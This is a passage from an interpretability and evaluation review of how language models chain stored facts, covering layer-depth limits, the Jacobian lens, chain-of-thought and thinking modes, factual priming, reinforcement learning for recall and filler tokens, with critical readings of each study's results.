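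Wang and colleagues explain both results by counting how many facts a model has to store. Let N be the number of single facts, and φ the number of two-hop training statements per single fact. A model that memorises everything stores (1 + φ)N facts, or 8.2N when φ = 7.2. A model that chains facts stores at most 2N, because it needs at most two copies of each fact, one in the lower layers for the first lookup and one in the upper layers for the second. Training penalised large weights, which favours the solution that stores less. The models also generalised sooner when φ was higher.

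Training doesn't push a model to store a second copy of a fact in its upper layers if that fact never comes second in a training chain. Wang and colleagues found that the model still identified the bridge entity in the failed chains, so the break was at the second lookup. The same 2,000 entities appeared in both kinds of fact, so familiarity with the bridge was not enough. This is evidence against the idea that a model only needs to have seen the bridge as both an answer and a starting point, at least for small models trained this way.

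By contrast, after long training, the models could compare entities using facts that had never appeared in a comparison. To decide which of two people is older, a model can look up both ages at the same time in its lower layers and compare them higher up, so it needs only one copy of each fact. Greenblatt found a similar difference in much larger models, which could add the numbers from two independent facts far more reliably than they could use the sum to look up a third fact.

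These were small models trained on invented data, and ordinary pretraining text is far less uniform. A popular fact probably appears in many arguments that use it as a second step, so a large model may well have a copy in its upper layers. If this account is right, models should have more trouble with obscure facts that texts state but rarely use in further reasoning.

### Where a new fact is stored

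In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tested the depth constraint by controlling which layers of a pretrained model could learn. They taught OLMo-7b, an open model with 32 layers, invented facts that connect to real ones. In some cases the new fact comes first in the chain, as when the model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo and should infer that people in his city speak Japanese. The new fact comes second when the model learns that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo and should be able to name the mayor of the city that contains a particular Tokyo temple.

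During fine-tuning, the researchers froze either the first 24 layers or the last 8, so that the others had to store the fact. They scored the model by the average rank of the correct answer among the options, where 0 means that it always came first:

| Layers frozen | New fact on its own | Chain with the new fact first | Chain with the new fact second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
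| First 24 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| All | 9.1–9.2 | 9.3 | 9.5 |

This is strong evidence for the depth constraint, because the model recalled the new fact perfectly wherever it was stored, yet could use it in only one kind of chain. A direct question about a fact therefore cannot show whether the model can reason from it. Feng and colleagues conclude that anyone editing a model's knowledge should change the fact at every depth. Putting facts in the right layers may still not be enough, since Balesni and colleagues trained two invented facts into successive layers of Llama 3 8B and could not get the model to chain them.

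*Dynamic Weight Grafting*, which transfers selected weights from a fine-tuned model to the original one, also found that a model can retrieve a new fact either while it processes the entity's name or at the last position, just before it answers. Sometimes either route is enough, and sometimes the model needs both.

### The order of facts and their implications in training

Feng and colleagues also asked how a model learns to use a new fact in an inference. They propose that it learns this when it reads an implication of a fact it already knows, because it can use the stored fact to predict the implication. If it reads the implication before the fact, it can only memorise the sentence.

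The researchers tested this with two nonsense relations, "dax" and "wug". They paired each city with an animal, such as Tokyo with a tiger, so "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained one model on all the "dax" facts before the "wug" implications, another in the opposite order, and a third on a mix of both. All three learned the training sentences. The researchers then taught each model "dax" facts about new people and asked for the "wug" implications.

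The model that had read the implications first did much worse than the other two. The effect also appeared in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of similar size. So two models can recall the same facts equally well but differ in whether they can reason from them, because of the order of their earlier training. The implications-first model still generalised a little, which the proposed mechanism does not explain.

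In a further experiment, the researchers isolated what OLMo-7b had learned from the implications. They took the change in its weights while it learned them, after it already knew the facts, and added this change to a copy that had learned different facts about the same people. If F stands for the original facts, F′ for the different ones and I for the implications of F, the new weights were

W_graft = W_F′ + (W_F,I − W_F)

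The grafted model had never read the implications of its facts, but the average rank of the correct implication improved from 9.13 to 1.13. When the graft came from a model that had learned the implications without the facts, the average rank was only 8.38. The transferred weights must therefore contain something more general than the original sentences. The model also favoured some of the original answers, so part of its learning was memorisation.

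*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) describes this difference by calling facts "active" if they support new inferences in a given task and "inert" if they can only be recalled. How easily a linear method could read a fact from the model before fine-tuning was a better predictor of whether the fact would be active than recall was. The inferences in that work follow statistical patterns instead of strict two-hop chains, so it is only indirect evidence about chaining.

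### One prompt, two routes

A model may also answer a single question by two routes at once. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported an example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When they asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin".

Researchers drew an attribution graph to see how a model identified Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. They replaced the model's MLP blocks with an approximation made of more interpretable units, called features, and traced how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the answer. In one path, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour Austin. Another path ran directly from Dallas to Austin.

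When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This shows that the two-step path affected the answer, but the model may not have needed the path to answer "Austin", since the direct link also favoured Austin. The model both reasoned and used a shortcut, so asking which of the two it did is misleading for a question like this.

### The Jacobian lens

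An attribution graph explains one prompt at a time. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic researchers in July 2026, introduced a more general way to read intermediate results, called the Jacobian lens. It estimates how the remaining layers would usually transform an intermediate vector before reading it, whereas the logit lens treats the vector as if it were already in the form used by the final layer.

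A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how a tiny change in each number of the vector at layer ℓ and position t would change each number in the final layer's vector at position t′, which is either the same position or a later one. The researchers averaged it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

To read a vector h_ℓ, they multiply it by this average and apply the model's usual last steps:

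lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The function norm rescales the vector, W_U converts it into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If J_ℓ leaves the vector unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens. Averaging over many prompts identifies words that a vector generally makes the model more likely to write, at that point or later, rather than words it makes more likely only in a single context.

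For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the intermediate layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the vector's components along the directions for "spider" and "ant", leaving the rest unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 two-hop prompts, such swaps produced the answer that fits the new bridge in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the bridge took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model used the bridge to find the answer, rather than the swap inserting the answer directly, as it could if the direction for "ant" already contained some "6".

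The directions the lens identifies make up only a small part of what the model represents. In 90 two-hop prompts, the researchers used a separate method to find a vector for each bridge, then split it into a part the lens could read and a remainder. The readable part typically accounted for 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers stopped the remainder from affecting the readable part, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%.

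They compare the readable part to a "global workspace", a neuroscience term for a small store of information that many brain processes can use. They do not claim that models have subjective experience or the brain's architecture. For chains of facts, the useful claim is only that many later operations can use a bridge entity once the model has written it into this shared form.

### What suppressing the workspace damages

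If multi-step reasoning depends on these representations, removing them should damage it. At each position, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions across a band of layers, except those for words the model was already likely to write next. In Sonnet 4.5, removing them across the widest band cut accuracy on the two-hop prompts from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Accuracy barely changed on multiple-choice questions and on questions whose answers were in a supplied passage.

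The effect on simple recall is less clear. The researchers list one-step recall among the tasks that don't need the workspace, and the multiple-choice results support this. But on TriviaQA, which asks open questions, Sonnet 4.5 scored well below the smaller, untreated Haiku 4.5 after the same treatment. Some of those questions may need more than one lookup. It may also be easier to recognise an answer than to produce it, as with reverse questions.

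Swaps on single-fact prompts also suggest recall makes some use of the workspace. Replacing "France" with "China" inside the model changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, the intended answer was the model's top answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a stronger swap. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

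The lens can miss steps in a chain. In its basic form, it covers only concepts whose names are a single token, which excludes many people and places. Its output is also mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and the researchers acknowledge that either nothing is there to read or the lens cannot read it. Biran and colleagues found bridge entities a little over a quarter of the way through the layers of Llama 3 8B, so if the lens showed no bridge entity at that depth, that would be weak evidence that the first lookup had failed.

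### Answers that appear before the bridge

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, challenge the picture of one lookup after another. They used Patchscopes on chains of two to four hops that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B answered correctly, and recorded the earliest layer at which each entity could be decoded. The averages for Llama 3 8B, before filtering out noisy readings, were:

| Hops | First bridge, at the end of the subject's name | Final answer, at the last position |
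|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

The bridge came well before the answer on two-hop chains, but the answer came first on four-hop chains, even after Liu and colleagues filtered the readings. The result was weaker in GPT-J, where the first bridge of a four-hop chain still came before the answer (layer 5.4 versus 9.5), though that model answered only 42 such chains correctly.

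Liu and colleagues suggest that the early layers recall many related entities at once, sometimes including the answer, and that attention in later layers selects among them. Their interventions indicate that this early recall influences which answer the model chooses, especially in weaker models and on longer chains.

This does not refute the depth constraint, which applies to successive lookups, not to shortcuts. If the answer appears at layer 4 and the bridge only at layer 6, the model must have found that early trace of the answer without the bridge, perhaps through a direct association between words in the question and the answer. Liu and colleagues kept the chains for which a model got the full question and each individual fact right, which does not exclude shortcuts, whereas Biran and colleagues tested for them.

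Early recall and later ordered steps can also occur in the same calculation. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the Jacobian lens showed 21, 42 and 49 becoming more prominent together. Then 21 ranked first about 71% of the way through the model, 42 about 8 percentage points later, and 49 only near the end. A tester who looked only for the first trace of each number might have missed this order.

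### What a decoded entity proves

Decoding an entity from a vector shows that a particular method can get from that vector to the entity's name. Patchscopes uses the model itself to decode the vector, and the model's layers can look up facts along the way. A vector that represents only the song "Imagine" might lead the model to mention John Lennon while describing the song, even if the model had not yet identified him when processing the original prompt. Decoding a bridge entity early therefore doesn't prove that the model had already identified it at that point.

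The earliest layer where an entity can be decoded is also an unreliable measure, because a single chance success can make the entity seem to appear too early, and more attempts per layer make this more likely. If the method fails to decode an entity, the model may still represent it in a form the method cannot read.

Interventions provide better evidence. If replacing the bridge changes the answer to the one that fits the new bridge, the model must be able to use what was replaced. Merely losing the right answer proves less, since almost any large disturbance can cause that. For an open model that fails a chain despite knowing both facts, a tester can combine the methods:

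| What the tester finds | Where the chain probably breaks |
|---|---|
| The bridge cannot be decoded, and inserting its vector from a prompt that names it gives the right answer | The first lookup |
| The bridge appears only in upper layers, and moving it to a lower layer gives the right answer | The timing of the first lookup |
| The bridge appears early, but strengthening it does not make the right answer more likely | The second lookup |

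The tester should run the same interventions on chains the model gets right. If inserting or moving a bridge often disrupts those chains, a failed repair is weak evidence about the original problem.

### Reusing the same layers

Back-patching is a manual way to give a model a second run through its lower layers. A looped transformer reuses its layers by design, so it should do better at chains of facts if ordinary models fail because their upper layers lack facts that their lower layers hold.

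Wang and colleagues tried a simple version by giving the last four layers of their 8-layer model the same weights as the first four and training it as before. The model began to answer two-hop questions about facts that had appeared in training only on their own, which the ordinary model had never managed. It learned this much more slowly than it learned new combinations of facts that training had already combined in other ways. Because the model still had only eight layers of computation, the improvement came from sharing stored facts between earlier and later layers, not from extra computation.

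This is the clearest support for the depth account, but it comes from one small model with invented facts. GPT-6 Astra's success on longer chains cannot settle whether the account is right, even if the model is a looped transformer. A better test would be to train two large models on the same data with the same amount of computation, one with shared layers and one without. If the depth account is right, sharing layers should help most when a chain's second fact rarely appears as a second step in the training text, and much less when a question only requires comparing or adding two independent facts.

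Looping could still fail if, as Balesni and colleagues suspect, a model represents the bridge one way as the result of the first lookup and another way as the starting point of the second. The second pass would then receive John Lennon's name in a form that the lower layers could not use. Training on chains might teach the model to make the two forms match, as it may have done in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but adding a loop to an already trained model would not.

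## Letting the model reason before it answers

An ordinary model can also send an intermediate result back through its lower layers by writing it down. Once it has written that John Lennon performed "Imagine", the lookup for his spouse can start from the first layer because his name is now part of the input. This avoids both the depth constraint and the mismatch that Balesni and colleagues suspect.

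A longer chain needs more written steps but no more layers. The drawback is that the model commits to what it writes. If it writes "Paul McCartney", every later step can read that name, and the next lookup will probably return McCartney's spouse.

### Scratchpads and chain of thought

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't spend more computation on a harder problem before it starts to answer. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) addressed this limit by training models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" first. To add 29 and 57, a model would write that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and only then write 86. With four worked examples in its prompt, a 137-billion-parameter model evaluated 20.1% of polynomials correctly with a scratchpad and 8.8% without one.

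A scratchpad helps only if the model can fill it in correctly. After training on just 374 real Python tasks, a model correctly predicted programs' outputs 5% of the time with a scratchpad and 10% of the time without one.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got large models to write out steps without further training by putting eight worked solutions in the prompt for them to imitate. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. Much smaller models often did worse than when they answered directly, because the steps they wrote were fluent but illogical.

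The worked solutions might have helped merely by reminding the model of relevant knowledge. To check, Wei and colleagues rewrote them so that the answer came first and the reasoning followed. These are the results, in percent correct, for LaMDA, another Google model, with 137 billion parameters:

| Task | Answer only | Answer, then reasoning | Reasoning, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 6.5 | 6.1 | 14.3 |
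| Judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 59.5 | 63.0 | 85.8 |
| Joining the last letters of two words | 5.8 | 0.0 | 77.5 |

In Wei and colleagues' control, the model reasoned after giving its answer, which brought almost no benefit. They conclude that working through the steps does more than activate knowledge. This is surely right for arithmetic, but the control is a weak test of whether written facts help recall. It shows that reading reasoned examples is not enough, but a model that answers first can't use anything it writes afterwards, because attention covers only earlier positions. The control would therefore have given the same result even if writing down a relevant fact did help the model recall the answer. For example, one of the sports questions depends on the fact that João Moutinho plays soccer, not American football, and writing that down can help the model only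 if it does so before giving its verdict.

Worked examples seem to help even when their logic is wrong. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) found that examples with invalid reasoning still gave most of the benefit of valid ones, as long as the steps were relevant to the question and in a sensible order. The examples mainly show the model what kind of text to write, so errors in them may do less damage than errors in the model's own reasoning.

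A model's answer may also be determined before it writes any reasoning, so reasoning that comes first in the text didn't necessarily produce the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tests for this by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and having the model answer immediately. If the answer is the same no matter how early the reasoning is cut off, the later sentences probably had no effect on it.

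### Thinking about a single fact

Reasoning before answering helps a model even with questions like "What year was Mary Engle Pennington inducted into the National Inventors Hall of ..." This is surprising because the model has nothing to calculate and no chain of steps to follow.

Gekhman, Herzig and four co-authors measured the effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which all let users turn thinking on and off. Each model has the same weights in both modes, so any difference comes from how the model uses them. They asked 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions with checked answers, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which uses fixed templates to ask for a person's spouse, a book's author, an artist's record label or a product's manufacturer. They sampled 100 answers to each question in each mode.

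Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets, and the gain often grew with k. Thinking nearly doubled some of Qwen3-32B's scores on SimpleQA-Verified.

Thinking could make the model more likely to give answers it already gives occasionally, or it could produce answers that direct sampling almost never reaches. Large values of k help distinguish the two. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 2% of its direct replies, and thinking raises this to 20%. Pass@1 grows tenfold, but pass@100 rises only from 0.87 to nearly 1, because 100 direct replies would usually have included the answer anyway. If thinking instead raises the rate from 0.01% to 5%, pass@100 rises from 0.01 to 0.99. A gap that persists at k = 100 is therefore evidence of the second effect.

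To compare models, the researchers combined the gains at every k into one number:

Ω = Σₖ k · gₖ / Σₖ k, where gₖ = (pass@k with thinking − pass@k without) / pass@k without

The sums run from k = 1 to 100, so the upper half of the range carries about three quarters of the weight. Less capable models had a higher Ω, which the researchers interpret as a sign that these models are worse at directly accessing what they know. Part of the difference may arise because gₖ divides by the starting score, so a rise from 10% to 20% counts as a gain of 100%, while a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 20%.

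Thinking helped even with questions that need only one step, so something other than breaking questions into steps must explain those gains. About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified are of this kind, and thinking did not help measurably more with the multi-step questions. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gain on multi-step questions was not clearly above zero. There were too few of them to rule out a moderate difference between the two groups.

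### Reasoning with thinking turned off

These comparisons assume that a model answers directly when thinking is off, but it may write out its reasoning in the reply instead. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of getting a direct answer. The first was to ask for the final answer without any working. The second was to write the opening of the answer for the model and stop it 16 tokens later, which left no room to reason.

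When asked for only the answer, 29 open models wrote more than 16 tokens on an average of 43% of school maths questions. Qwen4-Max, the most accurate of the 36 models in the study, exceeded that limit on 79% of competition maths questions, even with its reasoning mode off. Chain of thought improved its accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points over the answers it gave when asked for only the answer, but by 16.0 points over its forced answers.

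If the models in the recall experiments also reasoned with thinking off, the true benefit of thinking is larger than the measured one. Models may do this less on factual questions than in Ariel and colleagues' tests, most of which used mathematics and logic, where there is more to work out. On questions about Wikipedia passages, answer length did not indicate whether a model had reasoned, because many correct answers were long names.

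Forcing the answer by beginning the model's reply also carries a risk, because one model's answers changed unusually when researchers did this. A tester who can both request and force an answer should therefore report both results and read a sample of the longer replies.

### Repeating "Let me think"

Each token a model writes gives it another forward pass, so thinking might help even if the text contained nothing useful. Gekhman, Herzig and their co-authors tested this in Gemini 2.5 Flash by replacing its reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the original length, before having it answer. On SimpleQA-Verified, its accuracy on a single try was 0.262, compared with 0.206 when thinking was off. On EntityQuestions, it was 0.554, compared with 0.457.

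The model might answer better in thinking mode, whatever the reasoning contains. To control for that, the researchers left the mode on and wrote the sentence only once. The model did worse with this version than with the long one, so the extra length helped.

When the model wrote its own reasoning, its accuracy was about 0.28 and 0.57 on nearly the same questions. Repeating an empty sentence therefore seems to provide most of the benefit of thinking for a single try. But no length of empty text matched real reasoning across all values of k. The content of the reasoning probably matters most for answers the model rarely produces.

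On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of empty text increased with length up to about 2,048 tokens, then declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384.

On the Pennington question, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 2019 with thinking off and 2018, the correct year, with thinking on, even though its reasoning only restated the question and planned a web search it could not run. It also answered correctly after "Let me think" was repeated many times, but incorrectly after a single "Let me think". One question is weak evidence, especially when the wrong answer is off by only a year, but the averages show the same effect.

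### Factual priming

In its actual reasoning about simple questions, a model mostly lists possible answers, plans searches and recalls related facts. It rarely derives the answer. The researchers suspected that recalling related facts helps the model recall the answer, and called this factual priming. In their blog post, Gekhman and Herzig compare it to the finding that when people think of one concept, they can retrieve related ones from memory more easily.

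To test the idea, they had a model extract the facts from each piece of reasoning, then remove any that repeated the question or linked it to either the correct answer or the answer originally given. Gemini 2.5 Flash received the remaining facts either in its prompt with thinking off or in place of its reasoning with thinking on. In both cases, it did considerably better than with meaningless text of similar length. On EntityQuestions with thinking on, the short list of facts worked as well as full reasoning.

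The tenth king of Nepal is their worked example:

| What the model has before it answers | Answer |
|---|---|
| Only the question, thinking off | Jitari Malla (wrong) |
| Its own reasoning, which lists all ten kings | Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev (correct) |
| The facts from that reasoning, without the statement about the tenth king, thinking off | Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev (correct) |
| Meaningless text as long as those facts, thinking off | Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah (the seventh king) |

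The last row suggests that extra text alone was not enough here. The facts left in the list identified the first nine kings but not the tenth, so the model still had to recall the tenth from its weights.

This example is vivid but perhaps not typical. Once the model has listed the ninth king, Mahendra, it only has to recall who succeeded him. Many texts say that Birendra did, while few are likely to call Birendra the tenth king. The list therefore turns a hard lookup into an easy one, much as reciting the digits of π does. EntityQuestions is better evidence for priming in general, because the model has no such sequence to follow when recalling who wrote a book.

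The model could also have picked the answer out of the list of facts. The first filter removed only statements that tied the answer to the question, so the right name could still appear elsewhere in the list. The researchers then removed every mention of the answer and repeated the test. The benefit shrank, but the facts still helped much more than meaningless text.

A possible explanation is that each written fact adds names to the input, which gives the model more places to start a lookup, including forward lookups that can answer a reverse question. This would fit Calderon and colleagues' finding that thinking recovers many facts a model has encoded but can't recall directly. It remains a guess, because the priming experiments measured only the model's answers.

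Models without a thinking mode can benefit from the same approach if the prompt tells them what to recall. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) asked models what medical codes mean, such as 57.95, the replacement of a urinary catheter. DeepSeek-V3 was right 54.1% of the time when it answered directly and 71.7% when the prompt told it to recall the chapter and the group of codes first. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason, scored 77.8% with the direct prompt and 79.2% with the recall prompt. These were multiple-choice questions, so V3 may have improved partly by using the chapter to rule out wrong options.

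### False facts along the way

Because the model supplies the related facts itself, some of them will be wrong. Gekhman and Herzig and their co-authors used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check every fact in the reasoning samples, and compared those whose facts were all correct with those that contained at least one error. The table gives the percentage that ended in a correct answer:

| Question set | All facts correct | At least one false fact |
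|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Hard questions could explain much of this gap. A model that knows little about an obscure person will make more mistakes about them and also get the answer wrong more often, even if neither error causes the other. The checking rules may also contribute, since the checker had to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence for it. True but obscure facts could count as errors.

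The researchers therefore compared flawed and clean reasoning on the same questions, using only those with at least ten samples of each. They plotted each question's share of correct answers after flawed reasoning against its share after clean reasoning and fitted a line. The slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, where a slope of 1 would mean the flaws had no effect.

A slope below 1 is less convincing than it looks, because random sampling error in the horizontal values flattens a fitted line even when clean and flawed reasoning work equally well. If the true share for a question is 50%, an estimate from ten samples will typically be off by about 16 percentage points.

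Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They simulated a system that samples many answers to a question and keeps only those with suitable reasoning, and calculated its accuracy:

| Reasoning kept | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Contains facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Contains facts, all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Every question counts equally in each row, so harder questions can't distort the comparison. Removing reasoning that contained false facts added only 1.1 and 1.4 percentage points. If about half of the fact-containing reasoning on a typical question had an error, clean reasoning would beat flawed reasoning by roughly two or three points, rather than 15 or 39. False facts seem to accompany wrong answers to the same question, but most of the large gap probably reflects how hard the questions are.

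Even the small remaining gap does not prove that the false fact caused the wrong answer. If a model confuses a scientist with a namesake early on, that mistake may cause both the false biography and the wrong answer. A direct test would change one fact in otherwise identical reasoning and check whether the answer changed.

### Losing an answer by thinking

Thinking can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, ran Qwen3 models on TriviaQA with thinking on and off, and counted the questions on which the result changed:

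| Parameters | Right without thinking | Right with thinking | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 24.7% | 31.6% | 12.3% | 5.4% |
| 8 billion | 52.2% | 56.4% | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| 32 billion | 61.2% | 65.1% | 10.2% | 6.3% |

With reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the whole question set rose by about four percentage points, but it lost one in seven of the answers it had right without reasoning. In these cases, its reasoning often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". The model could evidently produce the fact, but its reasoning led it to abandon the correct answer.

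Thinking may not be responsible for every loss, because two runs in the same mode would also disagree on some questions if the software samples answers at random. Asking each question twice in the same mode would show how many changes to expect by chance. Given the losses, an auditor should still treat a wrong answer with thinking on as weak evidence that the model can't recall the fact, and ask again with thinking off.

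Longer thinking has a different effect from turning thinking on. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied how long 14 reasoning models thought about factual questions. Most models did not become consistently more accurate, and several gave more wrong answers, largely because they attempted more questions. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, 95% of the new errors on SimpleQA were on questions it had declined to answer after less thought.

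One of its traces shows how this can happen. The model first wrote that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then invented supporting details, wrote that it was "fairly sure" of the date, and gave it as the answer, which was wrong. With shorter reasoning, the model had answered that it did not know.

Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the lack of progress. An arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be worked out from the question. Everything the model writes comes from the question, its fixed weights and random sampling, so writing more can't add information about the birthday that the weights lack. This argument is correct, but it only limits the best result thinking could achieve. Direct answers may fall well short of that limit, so thinking could still improve on them, and Zhao and colleagues accept that turning thinking on can be better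 than leaving it off.

Extra reasoning can make a model less accurate about facts in the prompt. In *HalluWorld* (2026), extended thinking cut Claude Opus 4.6's error rate from 3.7% to 1.7% on what it could observe directly, but raised it from 20.1% to 25.2% on causes and consequences. The longer reasoning may have given the model more room to invent intermediate events. Training may add to the problem. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to decline a question, even one that has no answer.

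### Training a model to recall

In reinforcement learning, a model samples several answers to a question, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Developers have mainly used it to teach reasoning about maths and code. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, suspected that the resulting models don't reason as well as they could when recalling facts. In support of this, adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 60.1% to 61.2% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 32.0% on Natural Questions. It did not help on maths problems, where the model presumably reasoned well already.

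They then trained the same model on TriviaQA questions, rewarding correct final answers without restricting how it reasoned. Its score on new TriviaQA questions rose to 70.0%. It also improved on other question sets, from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions and from 25.5% to 27.6% on HotpotQA. On the much harder SimpleQA, its score rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be chance. Training the model to imitate its own earlier successful reasoning helped less, raising its TriviaQA score to 63.8%.

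It is unclear whether the model had learned to reason better. Its reasoning grew from 94 tokens to 107 on average, but Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement in quality. The trained model often just stated the right answer sooner. Training may therefore have improved recall itself, and the written steps may have been incidental.

*Beyond Reasoning* tests this by training models to answer without any written steps. The researchers removed every test question that asked for a fact in the training questions, so a better score could not come from learning the rewarded answers. Accuracy on Natural Questions was:

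| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on correct answers | Fine-tuned on its own correct answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% | 29.5% | 36.7% | 46.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 22.8% | 25.4% | 25.3% | 36.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.4% | 23.7% | 27.0% | 34.1% |

Models can therefore learn to access facts better without writing anything first. Prompting the untrained models to reason step by step helped less and was inconsistent.

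Some of the measured improvement may be in how the models phrased their answers. A language model graded the answers, and the researchers compared 200 of its verdicts with human ones. Its only mistakes were rejecting answers that people accepted, and it agreed with people on 89% of answers from before the models were trained and 95% of answers from after. This difference would inflate the measured gain by about six percentage points, although a sample of 200 gives only a rough estimate. The gains on Natural Questions are more than twice as large, so better phrasing is unlikely to explain them fully.

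The models could already produce most of the facts before training. After training, they did as well with one or two tries as they had done before with 16 or 32, but when both had 256 tries, the untrained models did nearly as well as the trained ones. Training mostly took answers that the model had produced occasionally and made them its most probable answers. After training, the model correctly answered about 52% of the questions that it had previously gotten right in 9 to 16 of 128 samples but not in its most probable answer.

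Training corrected the models' answers to 6% to 13% of the questions for which none of the 128 samples was right. Some of these correct answers were probably rare before training rather than inaccessible, since an answer with a probability of 0.5% would be missing from 128 samples about half the time. On SimpleQA, the models started at 4% to 5% and did not improve, because training can't reward a correct answer that never appears.

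Zhang and colleagues also rewarded Qwen3-8B for correct answers about things that its training data had probably never mentioned together, then tested it on different facts, which the data covered well but the model had failed to give in three attempts. It gave 10.1% of them, compared with 1.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. The starting score was zero only because the researchers had selected failures, and the model would have given some of these facts on a fourth attempt, so the comparison with fine-tuning is more informative than the rise from zero.

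The two studies differ on what makes this training work. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, repeatedly sampling new answers and fine-tuning on the correct ones did almost as well as full reinforcement learning (9.6%). In *Beyond Reasoning*, a similar procedure did much worse, which suggests that a model also has to learn from its wrong answers. The choice of training questions may explain the difference, but neither experiment isolates the effect of that choice.

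Thinking seems to give a model access to more facts than training it to answer without steps, because the advantage from thinking persisted at 100 tries, while the advantage from training had mostly gone by 256. But the comparison isn't fair, because the studies used different models and questions. The trained models were also still ahead at 64 tries, so the benefit of thinking might also have faded with more tries. Running both methods on the same model and questions, with at least 256 tries each, would test whether written reasoning gives access to facts that direct answers can't.

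## What a model computes over tokens without content

Repeating "Let me think." gave Gemini 2.5 Flash most of the benefit of real reasoning on a single try, and counting to 300 after a question helped some models chain facts. Such filler can help because of how a transformer divides computation between positions and layers.

### Wider, not deeper

Suppose a question has K tokens. Each layer of the model computes K vectors before the model answers, or K + M vectors if M filler tokens follow the question. The filler positions can attend to the question, and the answer position can attend to the filler positions. One filler position might hold tungsten's atomic number while another holds carbon's.

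Filler tokens don't increase the number of successive steps, because later positions can use layer 20's output at a filler position only from layer 21 upwards, but a word the model writes goes back in at the first layer. *Think before you speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) estimates that in a model with L layers, M written tokens allow roughly M × L successive operations, while M filler tokens allow only L. For 100 tokens and 60 layers, that is about 6,000 operations compared with 60.

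Filler should therefore help most when a task splits into parts that can be computed in parallel. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) built such a task, called 3SUM, in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. The model must say whether any three numbers in a list have a sum that ends in 0. For the list 3, 5, 9, 2, the answer is yes, because 3 + 5 + 2 = 10. This list has six pairs, and six dots could handle one pair each. The dot for 3 and 5 computes 8 in one layer and checks the list for a 2 in the next. The answer position then checks whether any dot found a match.

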